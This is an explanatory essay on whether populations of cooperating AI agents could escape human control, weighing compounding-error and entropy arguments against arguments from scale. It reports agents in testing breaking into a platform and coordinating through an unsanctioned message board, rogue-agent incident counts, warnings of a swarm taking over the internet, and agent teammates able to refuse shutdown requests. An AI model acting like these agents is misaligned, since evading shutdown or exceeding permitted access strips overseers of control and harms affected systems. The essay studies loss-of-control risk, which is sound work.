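# Whether a population of cooperating AI agents could become uncontrollable, and whether accumulating errors would prevent it

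## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies now run agents in groups, sometimes of thousands, and researchers disagree about whether people could lose control of such a group and whether the agents' errors would prevent that. Some think a large group could not stay dangerous for long because its agents' mistakes would accumulate until it collapsed into disorder. Others think size itself makes a group dangerous, because a large group does more than anyone can follow and keeps working when some of its agents fail.

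The question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that tracks reports of AI systems acting outside human control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a more capable swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

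### Agents, chains and parallel runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, and observes the outcome. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. By "plan", Reid and colleagues mean output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding. At an Anthropic conference where speaker after speaker used the word "agents" without defining it, the programmer Willison (2025) finally heard a short definition he was content with from a member of the company's staff: "models using tools in a loop".

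The loop separates agents from simpler arrangements of the same parts. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems in which programmers fix the sequence of model calls in advance. The simplest workflow is a chain, where each call works on the output of the previous one. For example, one call writes an outline, another checks it against some criteria, and a third writes the document. Programmers can put an automatic check between any two calls. They can also run calls in parallel, either by splitting a task into independent pieces or by giving the same task to several calls and comparing the answers, for instance by vote.

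An agent's run is a chain of steps too, except that the model chooses each step as it goes. An early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step, although the agent may notice it in the results and fix it. When several runs happen in parallel, a mistake in one stays in that run unless the runs exchange information. Most groups of agents combine chained and parallel work, because each agent works through its own long chain while others work alongside it, and the agents do exchange information.

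### How agents cooperate

Agents cooperate when they divide a task or pass results to one another, so that one agent's output changes what another does. There are three common ways to arrange this, and many systems mix them.

In the first arrangement, a coordinator assigns the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that reads a user's question, writes a plan, and starts three to five subagents that search the web in parallel. They report back, and the lead agent writes an answer or starts more searches. On Anthropic's own test, the system beat a single agent by 90.2%, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat. It also failed in ways a single agent cannot. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. Given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent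 looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Agents can also work as peers that exchange messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature in which several agents form a team, each with a mailbox that the others can write to. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a lead agent still creates tasks, but teammates can message each other without going through it and can claim the next free task from a shared list when they finish their work. The feature is off by default, but once a user turns it on, a team can form without the user asking for one.

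The remaining arrangement is a shared memory (a message board, library or file store that outlives the agents that write to it), which needs neither a coordinator nor messages. Each agent leaves material there that others find later. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 agents the job of writing a compiler, the kind of program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agents shared only a code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the repository software forced the slower one to choose another. Each new session started with no memory of earlier ones and used the notes and progress files in the repository to work out where the project stood. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just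 under $20,000, the agents produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. No single session lasted for more than a fraction of the project, so the agents relied on the repository to carry the work from one session to the next.

A population of agents is many agents running at once that can affect one another through messages, files or a shared environment. Journalists more often write "swarm", which CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines as a group of AIs working together towards a shared goal. "Population" is wider, because its members need not share a goal or an owner. For example, two companies' purchasing agents haggling in the same online marketplace belong to one population. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where a single organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share a set of rules, and the open internet,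 which has no central authority. This difference matters for control because an organisation can intervene directly in all the agents only if it governs them all.

The population also needs its own name because knowing its members may not be enough to know how it will act. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that interactions between agents can produce behaviour that nobody could predict from how well each agent behaves on its own. Anthropic's engineers saw a mild form of this in their research system, where small changes to the lead agent unexpectedly changed how the subagents behaved.

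### Three ways to lose control

Definitions of lost control differ in how much they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, uses a demanding definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses a more practical threshold, which Hindustan Times paraphrases as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary as a requirement for meaningful oversight.

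These definitions combine abilities that people can lose separately. A population is uncontrollable if people cannot reliably observe what it does, cannot reliably correct it, or cannot reliably stop it. Minor versions of each failure already occur in systems in use.

For a while, Anthropic's engineers could not observe why agents in their research system were failing. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, but the final answers looked the same whether the agents had written bad search queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. The engineers found the causes only after they added tracing, a record of what each agent does at each step.

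Correcting a system of agents can be difficult, even for its owner. Agents in the research system run almost continuously, and at any moment some are halfway through a task that a sudden software change could ruin. Anthropic therefore moves work to a new version gradually and keeps the old version running alongside it. Until the move is complete, agents on the old version still have faults that engineers have fixed in the new one. The delay does little harm when the fault is a poor search query, but it would matter more if the old agents were doing irreversible damage. *Regulating AI Agents* raises this worry about rollbacks, the standard remedy of restoring an earlier state.

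The example for stopping comes from Claude Code's teams. The user can ask the lead agent to send a teammate a shutdown request, which the teammate can accept and exit, or refuse and give a reason. If it refuses, the user can still stop it by selecting it on the screen and pressing a key. The user would be unable to stop it only if that key were also unavailable, for instance because the agent was running on a machine the user couldn't access.

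People stayed in charge in all three examples, which also show why the failures need separate names. An engineer can stop agents by cutting their power even if no one can understand their messages. A security team might read every message that agents exchange on someone else's servers but be unable to stop them. An operator who can both observe and stop a population may still be unable to correct it, and must then either let it run or lose its work. The word "reliably" also matters, because a control that works only when someone happens to notice the problem in time gives little assurance.

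### Two arguments

The argument that populations of agents cannot become a lasting danger, the argument from disorder, has four lines:

1. Every step an agent takes can go wrong.
2. Errors accumulate, because later steps build on earlier ones.
3. A larger population that runs for longer takes more steps.
4. So the population falls apart before it becomes dangerous.

Some who argue this way call the accumulation entropy, borrowing the physicist's term for disorder. Engineers call it compounding error, meaning that the chance of overall success falls as a task has more steps, each of which can fail. People who build agents acknowledge that errors can build up, and Anthropic lists the potential for compounding errors among the drawbacks of using agents. Carlini saw it happen late in his project, when the agents began to break old features of the compiler each time they added a new one. He responded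 with stricter automatic tests, which made it harder to add changes that broke existing code, but new features and fixes still frequently damaged older work.

How far errors accumulate depends on whether something catches them. Reid and colleagues treat software as an exceptional field because programs can check the output and mistakes surface quickly. In long-range planning, there is no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early errors compound over every later step. The argument from disorder is therefore most plausible where checking is slow or impossible.

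The opposing argument, from scale, starts with the people who are supposed to be in charge:

1. More agents produce more activity than people can follow.
2. Agents share what works, so one agent's discovery spreads to the rest.
3. No single agent is essential, so the others carry on when one fails.
4. So people lose their grip on the population.

The management writer Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit in the opening premise at perhaps fewer than ten agents. He thinks no person or group of people can keep track of more than that, and he wants large swarms outlawed. The number is his own estimate, and he offers no measurement to support it. In Carlini's experiment, 16 agents generated 140 million tokens in two weeks. Assuming three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need more than three years of full-time work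 to read it all. Carlini did not need to read it because he steered the agents mainly through tests, but he was uneasy about where this leads. He warned that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, though it rarely is.

The other two premises also describe ordinary engineering. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "leaves notes for the next agent", which is how the compiler project worked from one session to the next. Such notes can make correction harder: if people repair one agent while the shared notes still recommend the old behaviour, the next agent to read them may take it up again. As for dispensable agents, Carlini's harness replaced each finished session with a fresh one, so ending a session did not end the work. Anyone who wanted to halt the project had to halt the loops that started the sessions. (One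 agent did this to itself by accident, with a command that killed every running copy of the program its own loop depended on.)

Experts who accept much of this description still disagree about the conclusion. Lee is confident that people can keep control of AI. Matt Chessen of RAND, an American research organisation, told CBS News that swarms' capabilities already exceed people's ability to monitor and supervise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion varies greatly on how likely a loss of control is.

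### The premise that is missing

The argument from disorder concludes that a population falls apart. The argument from scale concludes that people lose their grip on it. Both conclusions could be true of the same population, which might botch most of its tasks while nobody could follow or halt what it was doing. If the argument from disorder is to answer the argument from scale, it needs a further line:

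5. What falls apart is thereby controllable.

People who rely on the argument seldom state this added premise, perhaps because "falls apart" suggests that the agents have stopped. The phrase covers several outcomes. Agents may fail at their assigned task but keep acting, lose touch with one another and each carry on alone, or stop altogether. The premise has to hold for whichever of these outcomes the errors cause. It also has to hold separately for observing, correcting and stopping the agents, since people may be able to do one of these without being able to do another.

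A defender could instead claim only that a disordered population is too incompetent to do serious harm, whether or not anyone can control it. This version replaces line 5 with the premise that serious harm takes more competence than a disordered population still has.

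## What entropy means, and whether it limits AI agents

The argument that accumulating errors would keep AI agents from becoming uncontrollable would be hardest to rebut if a law of physics supported it, because better engineering can reduce agents' mistakes but cannot change physics. People who invoke entropy usually want that support. However, the word "entropy" has two exact meanings and a loose one, and the physical law that entropy increases applies only to physical systems that exchange no matter or energy with their surroundings.

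### Three meanings of the word

Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. A drop of ink that has just fallen into still water has low entropy, because few arrangements keep all the ink in one place, and its entropy is high once it has spread. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not decrease, although a noticeable decrease is possible in principle but overwhelmingly improbable. A system that isn't isolated can become more orderly if it passes enough entropy to its surroundings, as a refrigerator does when it cools food and warms the kitchen.

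Information entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess the result. No law requires an observer's uncertainty to rise, and looking at the coin reduces it to zero.

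In the loose sense, entropy means everyday disorder, such as broken code, duplicated work or a plan that no longer makes sense. It has no unit, and no law governs it. This kind of disorder can be high when information entropy is low, and the reverse. A faulty program that prints the same wrong answer every time is useless, but its output has zero information entropy. An encrypted file looks like random noise to anyone without the key, even though nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, a population of agents could become harder to predict without becoming less capable, or it could fail predictably.

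### From entropy to safety, step by step

In May 2024 a contributor to an online forum about AI risk argued that entropy should make people less afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Forum readers voted the post down, but it sets out steps that a bare appeal to entropy leaves unstated:

1. Disorder tends to increase over time in any system, including an AI.
2. Even with unlimited computing power, an AI cannot simulate an open system (one that exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings) faster than the system itself runs.
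3. The AI must therefore predict by rules of thumb, which introduce errors.
4. The errors accumulate until its predictions resemble random noise.
5. Some prediction will still turn out right, so a weaker rival can win by luck or by observing the world better.
6. So no single AI stays dominant, and people keep their chance.

Step 1 applies the second law to all systems, although the law is stated for isolated ones. Step 2 is plausible only for a simulation that keeps every detail. Weather services can simulate tomorrow's atmosphere in a few hours because they leave most of the detail out. Steps 3 and 4 concern uncertainty and don't need the second law. The mathematics of chaos supports a version of them. Step 5 weakens the conclusion, because if better observation helps a weaker rival, it can also help the stronger AI.

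The post is about a single AI's predictions and dominance, and its author expects many competing AIs to persist. To conclude that a population would fall apart, one must also assume that agents can cooperate only while their long-range predictions hold. Much cooperation does not depend on such predictions. The 16 agents that wrote a compiler in Carlini's experiment had to know what was in their shared repository, and a forecast of the world a month ahead would not have helped them. Step 5 may even favour a population over a single AI. If luck decides which of many predictions comes true, a group that makes many different predictions has more chances to be right, provided it can tell in time which one to act on.

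A reply to the post disputed a different claim, that good people will create good AI and evil people will create evil AI. The commenter objected that this assumes the alignment problem, making an AI do what its makers intend, is already solved. Well-meaning people can create a harmful AI by mistake, somewhat as programmers create bugs. The objection also matters for the entropy argument, because noise in an AI's forecasts doesn't correct a mistake in its goal. An agent with a harmful goal and poor forecasts still pursues that goal, though less efficiently.

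### Why the second law sets a cost and no deadline

Thermodynamics alone, without the claims about forecasting, doesn't limit how long AI agents can run, provided the power stays on and someone replaces the parts that wear out. This is because the computers running the agents are far from isolated. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat. The second law requires that exchange to continue for as long as the machines work, so maintaining order in them takes a continuous supply of energy.

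Living things are the standing counterexample to the idea that order must soon decay. A bacterium maintains its internal structure by taking in food and shedding heat, and bacteria have lasted as a form of life for more than three billion years. Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, cites the energy needs of organisms as evidence that organisation has an unavoidable price. Organisms have been paying it throughout. (Whether errors pile up when agents copy from one another over many generations is a separate question, which the second law does not settle.)

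The theoretical minimum energy needed to erase information is also very small. Landauer's principle, which connects the two exact meanings of entropy, states that erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one kilowatt-hour would be enough to erase roughly 10²⁷ bits. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, and their owners already pay for the electricity.

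The blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) describes the promise of superintelligence as being as silly as if carmakers in 1925 had promised a car that needs no fuel. Its supporting mathematics describes an "inaccessible game", a system that exchanges no information with observers and in which entropy increases under constraints. The post derives a counterpart of Landauer's principle from this game, but says that errors are expected and that the work is a long way from its destination. Even if every step were sound, the work could not yet show that agents must fail, because the game is isolated, while agents constantly take in information from outside and act on the world. Agents also run on an external energy supply, so the comparison with a car that needs no fuel doesn't apply to them.

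### Whether cooperation itself becomes too expensive

A population of agents might have enough power but still be unable to exchange the information its members need to agree. Anand, a physicist at the University of Rochester, claims to prove that the information needed for full agreement grows with the square of the number of agents. The preprint illustrates this with diners splitting a restaurant bill. Four diners who want to split it fairly according to who ate what exchange about 110 bits. Eight diners who also consider dietary restrictions and differences in wealth exchange about 1,210. Anand puts human working memory at around 100 bits, so the larger party gives up on accuracy and splits the bill evenly.

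The general result is a lower bound on the length L, in bits, of any set of rules and messages that brings the agents to agreement:

L ≥ N K log₂K (1 − ρ) + [N(N − 1)/2] × [d(d + 3)/2] × log₂(1/ε)

Here N is the number of agents, K is the size in bits of each agent's internal model, and ρ is the overlap between those models, from 0 to 1. The agents have d objectives that may conflict, and they must agree to within a precision ε. The part before the plus sign is the number of bits needed to describe what the agents believe. The part after it is the number of pairs of agents, times how many numbers each pair must exchange about its objectives, times the bits each number takes. Anand gets d(d + 3)/2 numbers per pair by assuming that an agent summarises its objectives with d averages and d(d + 1)/2 figures for how the objectives vary together.

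For 100 agents with two objectives and a precision of 1%, there are 4,950 pairs, each exchanging five numbers of about 6.6 bits. That comes to roughly 164,000 bits. (The preprint prints 76,000, which does not follow from its own formula.)

The proof assumes that the agents differ from one another, that they begin without knowing what they have in common, and that every pair must exchange a full account of its objectives. Many populations of AI agents fit these assumptions badly. Copies of one language model have nearly identical internal models, so ρ is close to 1 and the first part of the bound is close to zero. If the copies all work for one user on one task, they may have a single objective. Anand argues that even very similar agents must communicate to discover their similarity, but much of this communication is unnecessary if a programmer gives every agent the same instructions. The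 bound fits better when agents belong to rival companies and have different objectives.

Organisation further reduces the work of coordination, as Anand's own derivation shows. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs. If the agents split into 100 groups of ten and each group deals with the others as a unit, only 9,450 pairs have to exchange information. Anand objects that this abandons complete agreement, because detail is lost at each level of a hierarchy. The loss is real, but human organisations routinely accept it, and Anand concedes that systems which survive probably find ways to avoid some of the work that complete agreement would require.

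The bound is also much easier for computers to meet than for diners. The 164,000 bits that 100 agents need come to about 20 kilobytes. With the same settings, 1,000 agents would need about two megabytes. Agents that write to one another in English use many more bits than the theoretical minimum, but the formula does not give a size at which a population must break down.

Anand suggests that a large group with many objectives would refute the theory if it stayed stable without using resources for coordination. Anand considers Wikipedia consistent with the theory rather than a counterexample, because its editors work on it constantly and backlogs still persist. About 40,000 active editors maintain some seven million articles, and editors averaged 5.8 hours of work a week in 2015. On that account, a group can last as long as its members keep working, which AI agents can also do.

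The rest of the theory fits poorly with the idea that large populations fall apart. Anand argues that groups favour solutions their members can easily find over accurate ones, and that a group tends to keep its solution until circumstances change a great deal. If this is right, a large population of agents would settle on a crude solution and stick with it. Its work might be poor, but anyone trying to correct it would have to overcome that persistence.

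### How far ahead anyone can predict

The claim about forecasting has much better science behind it. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. As Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, explain, a small starting error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

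T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose a buoy drifts along a channel and the error in its predicted position doubles every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A crew measures its position to within a metre and needs to predict it to within a kilometre. The error reaches a kilometre in about ten days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. An instrument accurate to a millimetre, a thousand times better, would add only about ten days to the forecast, and another thousandfold improvement would add about ten more.

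The crew can do far better with the original instrument if they use it every day. The error grows from one metre to two between measurements, each new measurement brings it back to one, and this can continue as long as the crew keep measuring. In terms of information entropy, the crew lose one bit of information about the buoy's position each time the error doubles, and they regain it with each daily measurement. Boffetta and colleagues describe a general form of this link, in which the rates at which errors grow limit how fast a chaotic system produces new information.

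The formula is only a first approximation, because λ is a long-run average and errors in a real system grow faster at some times than at others. Much of *Predictability* is about such complications. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* shows that in turbulence, where large and small motions change at very different speeds, the useful forecasting time may be unrelated to λ. Forecasters can follow a storm for days even though they cannot predict a single gust a minute ahead. A high error rate in the details therefore does not imply that the broad outcome is unpredictable. λ also does not describe the mistakes a language model makes at each step of its output, for which engineers use a different formula.

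Heninger (2023) used pinball to argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

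Chaos rules out some of the more elaborate stories about dangerous AI. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says one carefully chosen thing to a person. The remark changes the person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because it would pass through inherently unpredictable systems.

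An agent doesn't have to plan that way, because it works in a loop, more like the crew that measures the buoy every day than a forecaster who measures once. In a similar example from AI Impacts' discussion, people might partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew.

One commenter on the forum copy of Heninger's essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that a limit on prediction is not a limit on skill. As Heninger had acknowledged, professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it safely. The commenter also pointed to experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold in place a hot, chaotic plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds. These systems aren't especially clever, but fast control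 can make up for poor prediction and weak interventions. Slower control can also work if prediction is good.

Fresh observation helps an agent only if it can see the relevant part of the world, sees it often enough, and still has time to act. An agent that can only read another agent's report of what happened may repeat that agent's mistake instead of correcting it. Frequent observation also helps much less where feedback takes months or one wrong action cannot be undone. The limit on prediction is therefore most serious for agents with long plans and little feedback.

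### Whether unpredictability favours people

An unpredictable world could still protect people if it hindered AI agents more than humans. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose case AI Impacts summarises, argued that superior intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term goals, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. As evidence they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If intelligence helps least in the jobs with the longest horizons, people advised by narrower AI systems might be able to compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country.

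AI Impacts doubts the conclusion. The Swedish figures would look the same if chief executives needed some other quality, such as charisma, that trades off against intelligence. Intelligence also still helps with the hard task of finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world. And many of the things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable. On this view, chaos reduces a more capable system's advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

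*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that people achieve things despite chaos, so it cannot be true both that planning requires prediction and that chaos prevents prediction. Anyone who still thinks chaos rules out superintelligence would have to show that people have already found nearly all the world's regularities, leaving a more capable mind nothing new to exploit. That is hard to believe, because science continues to progress.

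The more careful defenders of the limit make a weaker claim. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, since it must obey the same physical laws as everything else. A commenter in the forum discussion of the same title accepts that some things are unpredictable but treats how far a system could surpass people as a separate question. A capable system asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Another commenter, in the pinball discussion, notes that an AI only has to beat humans, not physics. A player that matched the best professional, never tired and could play many tables at once would win nearly every contest without predicting the ball even one bounce further ahead. Populations of agents have the same advantage of numbers,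 even when no member is especially intelligent.

The formula also applies to people who supervise agents, because they need to predict what the population will do. Suppose their uncertainty about what the agents are doing doubles every ten minutes. If they checked once a day, it would double 144 times between checks, and they would have little idea what they would find. They would need to check every few minutes and be able to act on what they saw. Unpredictable agents may be less effective, but they are also harder to observe reliably, and software can usually observe and act faster than a person can.

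An agent that relies on fresh observations needs instruments or network connections to get them, and tools to act on them. A participant in the pinball discussion suggested that people could control AI by controlling its access to these, just as someone can put out a fire without understanding it by cutting off its fuel. This works only where people control that access, which they may not if the agent runs on someone else's computers.

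## The compounding-error formula and its assumptions

The argument from disorder rests on a calculation that applies to any process with many steps. Suppose each step has a chance e of going wrong, so that it goes right with probability 1 − e. If the steps are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for any other, their probabilities multiply. The chance that all n steps go right is then

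P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 steps is faultless only about 37% of the time.

The half-life of such a chain is the number of steps after which the chance of a faultless run falls to one half. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e). When e is small, −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e, so the half-life is about ln 2 / e, or 0.69 / e. This is about 70 steps at a 1% error rate and about 700 at 0.1%. The chance halves again over each further half-life.

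| Error rate per step | Steps until the chance of a faultless run falls to 99% | to 90% | to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,053 | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps at the same level of reliability. But requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the run. An agent with a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error has a 99% chance of doing so only if the run is cut to ten steps.

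The formula doesn't define a step, so an error rate means little unless the step is specified. At a 1% error rate, the chance of having made no errors falls to half after about 70 steps. That is about 50 English words if a step is one token, but it might be a day's work if a step is one use of a tool, such as running a program.

### LeCun's case against writing one token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token based on the text so far, including the tokens they have already produced. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that the formula dooms them. In posts on X, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defined e as the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, which has many branches because a question can have many acceptable answers. Training can make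 e smaller, he wrote, but cannot eliminate the problem. He proposed making the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

LeCun himself gave the main caveat in a 2024 interview, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether a model might be drawn back towards the truth, since its training text presumably contains more truth than error. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that training covers only a tiny part of all possible prompts. He said that random characters, or a few words swapped into another language, can be enough to make a model produce nonsense.

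This reply is about unfamiliar inputs, but the formula is about long outputs. The two can occur separately, since a model can answer an unfamiliar prompt with two words of nonsense or a familiar one with a sound page. The reply supports the formula only if producing a long output itself makes the model's input unfamiliar.

LeCun has not softened his conclusion. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar, he still wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. He has since left Meta to build "world models", systems that predict how the world will change. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In a debate summarised by The Decoder, he argued that predicting tokens cannot capture the continuous physical world. This objection would apply even if errors never compounded.

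He also has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributes this year's incidents with rogue agents to leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. But his lack of concern doesn't rest on thinking that unreliable models are controllable. The same criticism in the 2025 slides included the claim that language models "are not controllable".

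### If the error rate changes

The formula uses the same error rate for every step. If the rate varies from step to step, with values e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the chance of a faultless run is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). For small rates this is close to exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), so the chance depends on how fast the sum of the rates grows.

The formula assumes that the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, never changes. Suppose instead that it starts at 1% and falls slowly, so that at step t it is 1/(t + 99) and it reaches 0.5% at step 101. The chance of completing n steps without failure is then 99/(n + 99), which is 9% for 1,000 steps, compared with 0.004% at a constant 1% rate. If the rate fell fast enough for the sum of the rates over all steps to level off, the chance of success would level off too, and an agent that had survived the early steps would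 probably survive indefinitely. If the rate rises, long runs fail sooner than the formula predicts.

The most developed reply to LeCun attacks this assumption. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few that carry the meaning, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large remainder that grammar and context nearly determine. With k key tokens among n, they write

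P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and argue that e_non, the error rate of ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates. Reliability then depends on k. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential. If k grows with the square root of n, the decline lies in between. If k stops growing, because even a long argument turns on a limited number of decisions, success stops depending on length.

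The shape of the decline therefore depends on how k grows, and there is little evidence about that. The measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues rely on most puts key tokens at about 9% of natural text. If that share stays the same in longer texts, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, though slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, the half-life would be about 770 tokens instead of 70. The decline is slower than exponential only if the share shrinks as texts get longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their predicted curves are not fitted to data.

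### If errors are not independent

When errors cluster in certain runs, more runs are faultless than the formula predicts from the average error rate. In an extreme case, one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect. The average error rate is 1% per step, but 99% of runs are faultless at any length. In a more realistic case, half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is again 1%. After 500 steps, about 30% of runs are faultless, nearly all of them on easy tasks, while the formula with a 1% rate gives 0.7%.

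When errors cluster, more runs may be faultless, but a run that does go wrong may stay wrong to the end. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how one wrong key token can commit a model to a mistaken meaning, after which it writes fluent text consistent with the mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes precisely how errors accumulate when a program learns to control a robot or play a game by copying an expert. The program trains on situations that the expert got into. In a racing game, if the expert always stayed in the middle of the track, a program that strays to the edge has no example of how to get back, so its first mistake makes others more likely. In the worst case, it errs at every remaining step.

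Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound on the resulting cost grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has n steps and the learner makes its first mistake at any given step with a probability of about e. A mistake at step t can spoil the n − t steps that follow, so adding e(n − t) over all the steps gives about en²/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 100 steps would contain about five mistakes on average in the worst case, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the worst case to about 19 and the independent case to 0.2. The growth must eventually slow, because a run cannot contain more mistakes than steps.

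The chance of a run with no mistakes is (1 − e)ⁿ in both cases, because what happens after the first mistake cannot affect whether there was one. The quadratic result describes how much damage follows that first mistake, so it matters most when a few mistakes are tolerable.

Language models can show the same pattern. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits are correct. It suggests that wrong digits may lead a model to treat producing a wrong answer as its task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this kind of feedback by adding a fixed amount c to the chance of failure at each step for every error expected before it. If the failure rate is q when there are no earlier errors, the rate at step t becomes q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 1% and c at 0.05,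 the rate passes 10% by step 50 and would exceed 100% at step 96, by which point the approximation has broken down. The paper presents this model as an intuition and does not fit c or q to data.

Different training can break the feedback. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) uses a method called DAgger, in which the learner tries the task, an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as the expert teaching the learner to recover from past mistakes. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) addresses the quadratic growth in a different way, for learners that know how their environment responds to each action. A language model trained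 only on human text resembles the racing learner that never saw the edge of the track. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at tasks, which gives them practice in recovering from mistakes.

### If the agent can recover

The formula assumes that errors are never corrected. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends this assumption for autoregressive models on the grounds that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model writing token by token cannot delete what it has written, but it can write that an earlier statement was wrong and continue from the correction. An agent can also reopen a file it has damaged and repair it.

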